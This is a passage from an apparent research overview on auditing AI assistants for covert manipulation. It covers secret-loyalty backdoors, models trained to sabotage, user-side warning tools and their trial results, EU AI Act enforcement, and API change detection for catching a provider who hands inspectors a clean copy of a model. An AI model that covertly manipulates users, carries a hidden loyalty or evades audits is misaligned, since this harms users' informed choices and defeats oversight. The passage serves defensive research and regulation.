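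The experiment used fairly small models, and the loyalty appeared much less reliably when conversations differed from those used in training. A real campaign might therefore miss many of its intended users, which would limit the harm but also give auditors fewer chances to observe the loyalty.

Anthropic has tested its own audit on five models, including three it had trained to sabotage work inside the company. Those three did not try to hide. An audit should at least catch models like these, but a secret loyalty would be much harder to detect.

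### Warning the user during the conversation

An independent program could also read each reply as it arrives and warn the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the web browser, in which an animated dog alerts the user to flattery, brand favouritism and similar tactics. The researchers tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot whose replies included scripted manipulations.

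People followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7 percent with warnings at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to answer a question in writing, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not clearly better than with no warning. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand did not clearly help either. Each group had only about 30 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

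The warnings worked even though participants hardly ever identified the manipulation themselves. They could flag suspicious replies, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. The group that the warnings helped also didn't report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. Participants flagged a chatbot that pretended to be human more often than one that flattered them, yet they followed its advice nearly as often as the flatterer's. Noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate. The warnings may just have made people more cautious, in which case they might also put people off good advice.

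Fuller explanations may help users more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that highlights manipulative wording, labels the tactic and shows what the assistant may be trying to achieve. Among 488 people who asked a manipulative assistant for advice, those with the interface moved 78 percent less toward its hidden aim. They also considered it less honest and reliable. In an earlier trial, one user had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but couldn't say how until the labels appeared.

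That is a large effect, and it suggests that people resist better when they know the assistant's hidden aim. In the experiment, the researchers knew the aim because they had chosen it. A real warning program would have to discover it, which most of the audits above failed to do.

Detecting manipulative tactics does not reliably show whether an assistant is changing users' beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how much 1,035 people's beliefs changed during conversations with an AI, then applied four existing methods of rating manipulation to the transcripts. None of the ratings tracked the change in belief. Models did somewhat better when asked to predict the change directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A program that warned about every flattering sentence could therefore annoy users and still miss conversations that changed their beliefs.

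The people most at risk are also unlikely to install such a program. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a close friend may be offended by a warning about it. The program should come from a different company than the assistant and run on a different model, so that a culprit can't compromise both at once.

### Who can demand access

Most outside audits need the provider's permission to go beyond ordinary chat. The European Union's AI Act is the main law that can override a refusal. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

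The law would clearly cover a hidden instruction to push users toward violence. It might not cover the covert argument about basic income, because that argument barely changed anyone's opinion and its harm would be hard to name. The law covers manipulation by its effect as well as its purpose, so a provider couldn't escape it just by denying bad intent. But someone would still have to prove the effect, and measuring a small one takes thousands of participants.

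A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of the most capable models comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks they should assess and reduce. xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign any part of the code. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and examine a model through its API or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't mention training data among the means of access, but the Commission can request any further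 information it needs to judge compliance, and it should request the training data given what Lamerton and Roger found.

The Act gives independent researchers no such right. They could still provide grounds for an inspection, because a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a suspected risk, and a well-documented paired audit would be good evidence to give the panel.

A dishonest provider might then give the inspectors a clean copy of the model, so they would have to check that the public was using the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this from the replies alone, using inputs to which even a slightly altered model responds differently. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind. Inspectors could send these inputs to both the copy and the public service, from accounts that the provider can't connect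 to them. A match would be good evidence that the model was the same, but it wouldn't rule out a separate system prompt for a few chosen users.
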